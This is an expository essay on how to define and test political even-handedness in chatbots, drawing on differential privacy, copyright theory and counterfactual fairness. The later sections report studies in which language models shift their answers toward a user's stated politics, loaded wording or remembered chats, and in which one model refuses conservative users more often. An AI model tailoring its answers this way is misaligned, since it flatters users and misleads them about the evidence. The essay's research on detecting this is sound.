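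An accurate summary of a slanted collection of texts is slanted too. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 articles on the minimum wage favour raising it. A private count with an ε of 0.01 is off by about 100 articles, so the published share stays within about a percentage point of 70%. A model that picks up the same lean satisfies the guarantee, because no single article is responsible for it. The guarantee holds whether the lean reflects the evidence or merely the opinions of people who write about wages. Contributor-level privacy therefore keeps any one source from dominating the model, which is a narrower aim than even-handedness between political sides.

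### Rare views and small groups

The same arithmetic works against views that few people hold, but not against views with thousands of authors. Suppose only ten authors in the training data explain why each county should set its own minimum wage. Their combined ε is 0.1, so the model can describe their argument correctly at most 10.5% more often than if it had been trained without them. If it would otherwise be right 10% of the time, training on all ten can raise that only to about 11%.

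In experiments, private training has also reduced accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others. Fioretto and colleagues report that when Bagdasaryan and colleagues privately trained a model to classify the sentiment of tweets, accuracy fell more for African-American users, the minority group in the data, than for the majority. Hansen and colleagues attribute such results to private training suppressing unusual examples the most, because those examples would normally change the model the most. But Fioretto and colleagues warn that people often wrongly blame these disparities on unequal group sizes.

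Hansen and colleagues tested private training on five data sets and measured the performance gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. For one data set, a model had to identify hair colour in about 163,000 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Adding privacy at an ε of about 1 to ordinary training lowered overall accuracy from 95.4% to 93.2% but widened the gap from 56 to 77 percentage points.

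They then repeated the tests with a training method that focuses on whichever group the model serves worst. Combined with this method, privacy narrowed the gap on four of the five data sets. On the photographs, the gap fell from 51 points to 6, though accuracy also fell, from 95.3% to 87.3%. On American product reviews, the same combination cut the model's score from 0.90 to 0.34, which is so low that equal treatment would be worth little.

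Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove a limit on how much a private model and the best non-private one can differ in fairness. The limit is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p}/n$, where $p$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $n$ is the number of training records, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. It is also smaller when the non-private model classifies each group's examples confidently.

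The proof assumes a "strongly convex" training problem, which has a single best solution, but training a large language model is not strongly convex. It also compares the private model only with a non-private one that may itself be unfair. None of these studies measured how private training affects political views, so the argument that it would suppress rare views rests mainly on the group calculation.

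### A precedent in copyright

Copyright researchers have already borrowed from privacy in a similar way. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the risk that a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. Their definition, near access-freeness, compares the model with a "safe" model that never saw the work. In its strictest form, a model $p$ satisfies it if, for every protected work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

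$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

A safe model is very unlikely to reproduce a long work by accident, so when $k$ is small the real model is unlikely to do so either.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. The final model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. In their example, each model reproduces a memorised work half the time, but the two works are different, so the final model never reproduces either. Unlike differentially private training, this method needs no added noise.

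A developer could divide publishers between the halves in the same way. If only one outlet makes a certain argument, the model trained without that outlet would rarely produce it, and the combined model would mostly drop it. If both models lean the same way to the same degree, the combined model leans that way too.

Two features of the definition suit copyright better than neutrality. Vyas and colleagues protect single works, since nobody can copyright a style, whereas a limit on political influence would have to cover everything an outlet publishes. The inequality also limits only how much more likely an output becomes, so it hardly restricts omissions. Suppose the safe model mentions job losses in 30% of its answers on the minimum wage, and one publisher's archive causes the real model never to mention them. Answers that omit them become 1.43 times as likely, which a $k$ of 0.52 allows.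 Differential privacy with δ at zero would forbid this, because it also limits how much less likely an output becomes.

### The copyright objections applied to neutrality

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects that such definitions block influence that the law allows. For example, copyright does not protect facts or ideas. A court let the broadcaster CBS draw heavily on an author's research into the supposed death of the gangster John Dillinger because the research's theories and evidence counted as facts.

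This objection applies at least as strongly to neutrality. If one newspaper discovers that an influential wage study used faulty data, a good model should change its answers. At an ε of 0.01, the model could give the corrected account only about 1% more often than if the newspaper had never published its discovery. This limit is hard to reconcile with the "truth-seeking" principle in the US executive order.

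Letting the safe model learn the newspaper's facts but not its opinions would not easily solve the problem. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that, because the final model has to stay close to every safe model at once, it keeps permitted material only if all the safe models have learned it.

In practice, other outlets would repeat an important correction, and the model could learn it from them. Slant spreads the same way, which underlies their other main objection. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince, and a model could infringe Goldsmith's copyright after seeing only Warhol's versions. Similarly, removing a think tank's report from the training data does little to limit its influence if hundreds of columns repeat its argument.

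Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts this point and proves a guarantee only for data in which at most one item derives from any protected work. A data set could contain a parody of the *Abbey Road* album cover or a copy of it, but not both. Cohen considers meeting this condition feasible for tens of thousands of items but "hopeless" at the scale needed to train a large model from scratch. Political arguments would be even harder to sort by origin, because writers borrow them freely and often nobody knows where they began.

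Cohen's defence against the charge of excessive strictness doesn't apply to political even-handedness. Cohen seeks conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, and a rule that also blocks some lawful uses still prevents it. In politics, blocking a legitimate source can itself create a slant, so a rule that is too strict may fail to keep the model even-handed.

According to Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, near access-freeness is also wrong about the law, since someone who copies a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Whether the neutrality version has the same flaw depends on its purpose. If the worry is that a publisher has too much influence over the model, it matters whether the model would have leaned the same way without that publisher, but a reader who gets a one-sided answer has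 the same complaint either way.

Cohen also found that, for any $k$ above zero, a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user recover its entire training set word for word, because each answer may reveal a little more. A political version of the definition would likewise let small tilts toward a source build up over many answers. Private training avoids this by limiting each source's influence on the model itself.

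Cohen's replacement, clean-room protection, considers everything a user does with the model. If a user would be very unlikely to copy a work when using a model trained without it, the user must also be unlikely to copy it when using the real model. A political version would say that a user who would get a balanced answer from a model trained without a certain publisher's work should also get one from the real model. This would define "prompted by" in the executive order more exactly, since a one-sided answer would count as prompted by the user only if the user would probably have got it without the publisher's influence. But Cohen concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user meets the condition.

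## Counterfactual fairness and the asker who might have believed otherwise

Counterfactual fairness compares what one model would give to two versions of the same user, whereas Cohen's clean-room condition compares what one user would get from two models. A decision about a person is fair in this sense if that person would have received the same decision had their race or sex been different. For a chatbot, the trait that varies can be the user's politics. The idea has a precedent in US employment law. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports a causal theory of discrimination by citing *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court considered whether an employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, all else being equal.

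### The definition and its three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their definition needs a causal model, which lists the relevant facts about a person and specifies how some of them depend on others. $A$ is the protected attribute, here the asker's politics. $X$ is everything else the system observes, and $U$ is the person's background, meaning unobserved causes that do not themselves depend on $A$ or $X$. The output $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$, every output $y$ and all attribute values $a$ and $a'$,

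$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a]$$

The subscript $A\leftarrow a'$ means that the asker's politics change to $a'$, and everything that depends on them changes accordingly. The evidence after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because both sides describe the same real person. For a chatbot, each possible answer must be exactly as likely as it would have been if this asker had held other political views.

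Suppose a café owner asks about the $15 minimum wage. The chatbot writes one sentence about employers' costs for every business term in the message, such as "payroll" or "margins". According to the causal model, the number of terms $T$ depends on the asker's work and politics:

$$T = K + 2A$$

$K$ is the number of terms the asker would use because of their work, and $A$ is 1 for a conservative and 0 for a progressive. The café owner is a conservative and uses five terms.

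The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background from the evidence, so $K$ is 5 − 2 = 3. Action sets $A$ to 0 and leaves $K$ at 3. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on $A$. As a progressive, the owner would have used three terms and received three sentences about costs instead of five, so the chatbot is not counterfactually fair.

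This chatbot fails even though it ignores what users call themselves. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at colour overcharges people of that race. If it also knew each driver's race, it could work out how much the colour reveals about aggression. The chatbot could similarly subtract two terms from every conservative's count, but it would first have to know who is conservative.

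In practice the background is harder to infer. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades. They assumed that exam scores and grades depend on race, sex and an unobserved quantity they called knowledge. They then estimated each student's knowledge and used only that estimate to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex. To check whether the ordinary models were counterfactually fair, they had to assume that their own causal model was true.

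### Direct and indirect paths

An attribute can affect a decision directly or through something else. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the most competitive departments. In the usual causal analysis, any effect of sex on the admissions decision is direct, and the effect through the choice of department is indirect.

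A chatbot without a stored profile sees only the message, so the asker's politics can reach the answer only through the text. A simple causal graph for the minimum-wage question looks like this:

```
politics    →  label, vocabulary, assumptions, question
background  →  vocabulary, assumptions, question
label, vocabulary, assumptions, question  →  answer
```

A tester who changes "I'm a conservative" to "I'm a progressive" and leaves the rest of the message alone tests only whether the label affects the answer. The chatbot could pass and still write a more sceptical answer to anyone who says "job-killing mandate" than to anyone who says "living wage". To test every way the asker's politics could affect the answer, the tester would need the whole message that the same asker would have written with opposite politics, and that message might have been about a different topic.

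Path-specific versions of the definition let a designer treat some paths as legitimate. In the version by Kusner and colleagues, the tester holds the features on legitimate paths at their real values, changes the attribute and recomputes the rest. They would allow Berkeley to consider an applicant's choice of department if the applicant controlled that choice. For the minimum wage, a designer might decide as follows.

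| Path | Example | Should it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "I'm a conservative" | No, unless the user wants something suited to their politics |
| Vocabulary | "Job-killing mandate" instead of "living wage" | No, if the question means the same |
| Assumptions | The user takes it for granted that a rise would close small shops | Perhaps, since the chatbot may need to correct a mistake |
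| Question | The user asks about job losses instead of poverty | Yes, since the user wants that question answered |

The causal model does not settle any of these choices, and neither does the phrase "prompted by" in the US executive order.

### Differences from the privacy bound

A tester can estimate the privacy bound's ε from a chatbot's answers alone, but testing counterfactual fairness also requires a theory of how the asker's politics shaped their message.

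The privacy bound also covers any two askers with the same question, while counterfactual fairness compares each asker only with their own counterfactual. Suppose a progressive accountant also uses five business terms. The causal model attributes all five to the accountant's work, so the corrected chatbot writes five sentences about costs for the accountant and three for the café owner. Their messages could be identical apart from the label. The corrected chatbot would then appear biased in a label-swap test and violate the privacy bound for every finite ε. The original chatbot would pass the swap test despite being counterfactually unfair.

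Counterfactual fairness also forbids any difference, while differential privacy only limits its size. Almost any change of wording slightly shifts a language model's probabilities, so practical tests have to allow some difference.

### Opposite politics in an otherwise identical life

Several critics doubt that the counterfactual person makes sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the common idea that discrimination is the effect of changing race in "otherwise identical units". If race shapes how people interpret someone's other traits, changing it changes what those traits mean, so the two people are no longer otherwise identical. On this view, calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, so a causal measurement cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment.

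Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example from religion makes the objection especially relevant to politics. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one link can change while the others stay the same. A model in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass therefore implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it is a mistake to treat such practices as effects, because they are part of what makes someone Catholic.

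Political views are similar. Supporting a higher minimum wage is part of what makes many people progressive. If a tester changes the café owner's politics but keeps every opinion about wages, taxes and unions, it is unclear what has changed apart from the label. If the opinions change as well, the counterfactual owner may no longer have the same question.

Even if the change makes sense, somebody has to decide what else changes with it. The owner's progressive counterpart might run the same café but vote differently, or might have grown up in another town and become a teacher. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that the answer can depend on which alternative world counts as most similar to the real one, and that there is no neutral standard of similarity. They want designers to state and justify such choices, including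 what they take the social category to be.

Kusner and colleagues reply that changing a person's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Researchers can also change how a decision-maker perceives race, for example by randomising the names on job applications. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, says the argument that race is too complex to be a cause is an old "zombie". Politics is probably an easier case than race, since people sometimes change sides, although whatever changed their minds may have changed other things about them.

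Testers of chatbots can avoid part of the problem because they only have to change a text, while the original definition requires imagining a different life for the person. But a similar problem remains, because changing one detail of a text can change what the rest seems to mean. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine a society that believes in witches, where onlookers see a woman move her lips and wave a stick. If she wears a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell, and otherwise they see someone talking to herself. A political label can have the same effect as the hat. "I'm worried about what this will do to my town" may suggest closed shops if a conservative writes it and low pay if a progressive does. A chatbot that answers the two differently may be stereotyping, or it may be making a reasonable guess about what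 each person means.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they defend their views on both what a cue conveys and which reactions to it are wrong. A label swap measures how the chatbot's answer changes with the label, but whether that change is unfair depends on whether the chatbot should have read the rest of the message differently.

### The demographic parity argument

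Demographic parity requires that the distribution of outputs be the same for each group. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to this. They prove that a counterfactually fair system satisfies parity if people's backgrounds are statistically independent of the protected attribute. Conversely, they take any system that satisfies parity, treat its output as the person's background, and build a second system that returns that background. Changing the attribute never changes the second system's output, so it is counterfactually fair. In their experiments, two simple parity methods also did better than three methods designed for counterfactual fairness.

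Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, objects that this proof treats a computed number as a real cause in someone's life. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the result depends on their choice of causal model, and that a system satisfying parity can fail under a model someone else supplies.

Silva's counterexample is easy to adapt to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot scores how well informed each message sounds, then gives detailed answers to the top half of progressives and the top half of conservatives, and short answers to everyone else. Parity holds, but a conservative in the top half might have been in the bottom half if they were progressive. If everyone would have kept the same rank, the chatbot is counterfactually fair. If the scores follow a normal distribution and people's real and counterfactual scores have a correlation of 0.5, a third of askers would have received the other kind of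 answer with the opposite politics. With no correlation, half would have. Nobody can estimate this correlation from data, because each person writes with only one set of politics at a time.

Kusner and colleagues admit that such assumptions are generally "unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every observed variable. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional and, when experts disagree, requiring approximate fairness under several models at once.

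A chatbot is easier to study than a college in one respect, because it is a computer program that a tester can run on any two messages to compare the answers. The link from the person to the message is uncertain, since nobody can observe what the café owner would have written as a progressive. It would therefore be risky to let the vendor choose the causal model. Using Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, a vendor could declare any chatbot counterfactually fair as long as it satisfies parity.

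Once some paths are legitimate, the two criteria can also differ in the opposite direction. If conservatives ask more often about job losses and the chatbot answers the question asked, the two sides will receive different answers overall. This violates parity but not a path-specific definition that treats the choice of question as a legitimate path.

### What the criterion costs

Counterfactual fairness can also rule out useful decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, simulated a college that chose among 100,000 applicants by race and test score. One group of applicants had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average scores. Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more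 diverse class.

Fairness leads to this lottery because the highest chance of admission given to any applicant must equal that applicant's average chance over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is equally high. If any applicant could have had any score, everyone must therefore have the same chance. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, decisions can depend only on features that the protected attribute does not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but not by test score.

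The lottery result does not depend on places being limited, although that limit is why the loss of graduates matters. A chatbot has no fixed number of good answers, but it still has to answer a question about wages and one about pasta in the same way if politics affects every part of a message and any asker could have sent any message if their politics had been different.

The result is more reasonable if the designer treats the choice of question as legitimate. Applying the theorem separately to each kind of answer then lets answers vary with the question but not with the label, the vocabulary or the user's assumptions. This guarantees asker invariance, with an ε of zero for each question. So under the theorem's conditions, a designer who accepts only the path through the choice of question gets a requirement that needs no causal model.

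The theorem has an exception when changing the attribute shifts everyone by the same amount, as in $T = K + 2A$. That is why the corrected chatbot could treat the café owner and the accountant differently and still be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. Politics surely affects some people's vocabulary more than others', so the two definitions should conflict less in practice than in that example.

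### Swapping words in a text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, adapted the idea to programs that detect toxic comments. One such program rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their definition, counterfactual token fairness, replaces the causal model with a list of identity words. If $f(x)$ is the program's score for a text and $x'$ is the same text with one identity word swapped for another, then for every such swap

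$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε limits the difference between two scores, unlike the privacy bound's ε, which limits a ratio.

They compared three ways to meet the definition. Blindness replaces every listed word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, and logit pairing penalises the program during training when a swap changes its score. On non-toxic comments, the average difference in score between swapped versions was 0.140 for the ordinary program, 0.127 with augmentation, 0.002 with the strongest logit pairing and zero with blindness. None of the methods changed overall accuracy much.

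The improvement mostly disappeared for identity words that were not on the training list. On those words, the gap was 0.091 for the ordinary program, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest logit pairing. Similarly, a chatbot trained to ignore "conservative" and "progressive" might still react to "libertarian" or "socialist".

Equal scores could also both be wrong. With blindness, the program rated the sentences about gay and straight people each 61% likely to be toxic. This removed the gap partly by making a harmless sentence about straight people look offensive.

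Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for swaps that change the correct answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight," so a good program should score them differently. The program trained with the strongest logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary program had caught, and 27 of those had asymmetric counterfactuals. It correctly classified 20 comments that the ordinary program had got wrong, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

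Many political questions are such cases. "Why do most conservatives oppose a higher minimum wage?" gains a false premise if "progressives" replaces "conservatives", and a good chatbot would correct it. Swaps are safer when the swapped word describes only the asker. Garg and colleagues suggest excluding asymmetric pairs, but then somebody must judge in advance which answers should match.

Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly swapped sensitive attributes without using a causal model. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) requires consistent responses to prompts that have the same intent and differ only in a sensitive attribute, and treats violations as software bugs. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) adds eight combinations of age, gender and nationality to otherwise identical requests for advice. Both test whether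 the attribute label itself changes the response.

Generated text also varies for reasons unrelated to identity. In *Compared to What?* (2026), harmless paraphrases of patient descriptions changed a model's diagnoses about as often as swapping the patient's gender did. A swap test therefore needs ordinary rewording as a baseline. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) recommends controlling the random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, when comparing paired prompts. It also warns that models infer protected attributes from names and hobbies, so a prompt may contain clues to the user's identity besides the swapped label.

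*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) brings back part of the causal reasoning. For records such as patients' health data, the researchers made one set of counterfactuals by changing only the sensitive attribute. For a second set, they also had a language model alter any other features it judged to depend on that attribute. A tester could use the second method to rewrite the café owner's whole message as a progressive's, changing the vocabulary and assumptions as well as the label. However, the rewritten message would reflect the language model's stereotypes of how progressives write.

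## What happens when only the asker's politics changes

Researchers test asker invariance directly by keeping the question fixed and changing only the information a model gets about the asker. Several large experiments published in 2026 do this with politics, using a stated identity, a loaded phrase or a stored memory. In most of them, answers move toward the asker's side.

### Names before politics

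The first large study of this kind on real chats varied users' names, not their politics. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real conversations as if the user had a different name. Their goal, "first-person fairness", was fairness toward the person using the chatbot rather than toward people it assesses, such as job applicants.

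One user asked for five projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects changed with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". Because results from single prompts are this erratic, they compared many pairs of answers from six models and subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, although the rate for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly.

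Eloundou and colleagues point out that changing only a user's name doesn't capture differences in how groups write and what they ask about. They also see a case for tailoring answers to demographic groups when users would benefit, but they object that names are an unreliable guide to demographics. That objection doesn't apply to users who state their politics.

### The same question from a conservative and a progressive

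In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. The main comparison used the 500 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

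For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican survey respondents.

| Stated identity | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models therefore leaned toward Democrats when the asker's politics were unknown and toward Republicans when the asker was a conservative Republican. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing language models, each model's share stayed within five points of its share with no stated identity, so the shift was not a reaction to just any introduction.

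Törnberg and Schimmel don't calculate an ε, but the shares they report allow a rough estimate. Suppose each answer is labeled either "closer to Democrats" or "not closer". The smallest gap their ranges allow is 85% of answers closer to Democrats for the progressive and 43% for the conservative. The "not closer" shares are then 15% and 57%, a ratio of 3.8, so ε is ln 3.8, or about 1.3. The largest gap is 93% and 14%, which makes the "not closer" shares 7% and 86% and ε about 2.5. A judge who saw the label of one randomly chosen answer could correctly identify the asker's side 71% of the time with the smallest gap and almost 90% of the time with the largest.

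This estimate pools 500 questions with one response to each, but the privacy bound has to hold for every question separately. Since both askers posed the same questions, at least one question must have an ε as large as the pooled figure, apart from random error, and some probably have a far larger one. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their prompts, the models usually chose the same option every time. If a model always picks one option for conservatives and another for progressives, no finite ε is large enough for that question.

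### Why the shift is lopsided

Answers moved about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two sets of answers, they moved an average of 0.081 toward Republican respondents' answers for the conservative and 0.010 toward Democratic respondents' answers for the progressive. All six models showed this asymmetry.

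A ceiling explains part of the difference. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by at most 25 points for a progressive but can fall by 75 for a conservative. The progressive introduction raised the shares by 10 to 17 points out of a possible 23 to 30, which is between a third and three-quarters of the maximum increase. The conservative introduction lowered them by between a third and nine-tenths of the maximum decrease. As fractions of the possible change, the two effects are much more similar than the eightfold ratio suggests.

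Törnberg and Schimmel also considered whether the models hold a fixed left-wing position. If they did, the models furthest to the left should have been the hardest to move, but those models shifted right the most, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because six pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The shift is also measured from the starting point, so if every model had ended in the same place for the conservative asker, the ones that began furthest left would automatically have moved the most.

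### The imagined auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models adjust their answers even when the prompt states no identity, responding as if the asker were a researcher who expects a left-leaning answer. Researchers normally treat such prompts as neutral. If the argument is right, earlier findings that language models lean left partly reflect this adjustment.

To check, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. When the asker stated no identity, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic figure rose to 87% with the progressive introduction and fell to 19% with the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey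 analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

Other results fit this account less well. On a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, the models placed the unnamed asker at 3.9, almost in the middle. A model might also name the Democratic option because it rates that answer best and assumes a researcher wants the best answer. And when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree, answers moved away from Democrats by only about 0.03 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The shift should have been larger if an imagined academic were the main reason for the left lean.

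The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that stated politics change the answers than that an imagined auditor produces the usual lean. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove the lean, and they doubt that anyone could write one, because any wording suggests some kind of asker.

### Labels, loaded words and assumptions

A stated identity is the most direct causal path from a person's politics to an answer. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this path and two less direct ones in *Framing the Narrative*. Their data set, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They ran it on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 from autumn 2026.

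| Path | What changes | Example | Effect on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A short biography of the user | "liberal" or "conservative" | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |
| Vocabulary | Contested terms in the same question | "the Ukrainian government" or "the Kiev regime" | 0.74 on average |
| Assumptions | The premise of the question | Immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive, or they depress wages | 1.14 on average |

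Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call the pattern ideological mimicry, adapting the term from "moral mimicry", an earlier name for models' tendency to produce moral arguments that suit a given political identity. On average, every model they tested moved toward the side the wording signalled, in both multiple-choice and written answers.

Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Both figures are averages of the multiple-choice and written formats. Open-weight models reversed in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of written ones, though the written figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of three grading models scored the answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two reversed in at most 0.9%. Some reversals are ordinary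 variation, since models occasionally contradict themselves when given the same prompt twice.

The vocabulary test also changes the meaning of some prompts. One pair replaces "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation", and the first phrase includes a claim about who started the war. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that such terms aren't strictly equivalent. The premise test changes even more, because its written questions ask for different things. A model asked "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" will naturally discuss lost jobs. It could correct the premise, but some of the measured shift comes from answering the question as asked, which many designers would allow.

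The biographies give the cleanest test of asker invariance because the wording of the question stays the same. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education, which had small and inconsistent effects. So the models mostly didn't infer a user's politics from demographics, at least when the biography also stated the user's politics.

The stance scores leave out refusals, which can reveal the asker's politics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, even after retries, and its failures were more common when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded it from the biography results for this reason. A judge who saw whether the model had answered would still have had an advantage in guessing the user's politics.

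Their results also complicate the ceiling explanation. Compared with plain survey questions, wording that favoured the side liberal biographies pushed toward moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. This asymmetry is the opposite of the one in the Pew questions. But the survey questions differed from the reworded ones, so this comparison is less exact than the one between matched pairs.

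Something similar may happen in public discussion. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) found that Reddit comments probably written with a language model's help were more likely than others to echo the post they replied to.

### Identity and opinion

Users who say they are conservative haven't said what they think about the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated political identity from stated opinion. They gave 13 models short news items on 450 policy dilemmas and added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

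Models that reacted more to users' political identity tended to react less to their stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points between its shifts for right-wing and left-wing identities, but it moved slightly away from users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. A tester who used only stated opinions would have found Kimi K2.5 fairly resistant to flattering users.

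Shifts caused by identity are also harder to notice, because a response could lean toward the user's group by omission and still look balanced. The graders found that 9% of responses left out one side's facts or arguments when there was neither an identity nor an opinion cue, compared with 20% with an identity and 28% with an opinion.

In some cases the user's identity outweighed the opinion they expressed. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. The graders agreed less closely on responses to users who gave both an identity and an opinion, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

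Models can treat askers differently for reasons other than mimicry. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, had simulated users argue with four open-weight models over five turns. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. The arguments differed too, so this doesn't test the political label alone, but agreement with the user's conclusion can't explain the gap because both users defended the same one.

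The preference also depended on training. Elbouanani and colleagues further trained copies of a model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that other researchers have found to be further right. The articles from the two sources were matched. The gap in favour of left-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. A chatbot can therefore fail asker invariance by consistently favouring one side's users, as well as by agreeing with everyone.

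### When the chatbot remembers

Outside experiments, people rarely state their politics before asking a question, so a chatbot is more likely to infer them from earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of ordinary chats by 38 US college students. They then asked two models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without the student's chat history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views.

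Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics from the history, and it improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when those inferences were most accurate. The effect is modest and the sample was small, but the chats were everyday ones that mostly had nothing to do with politics.

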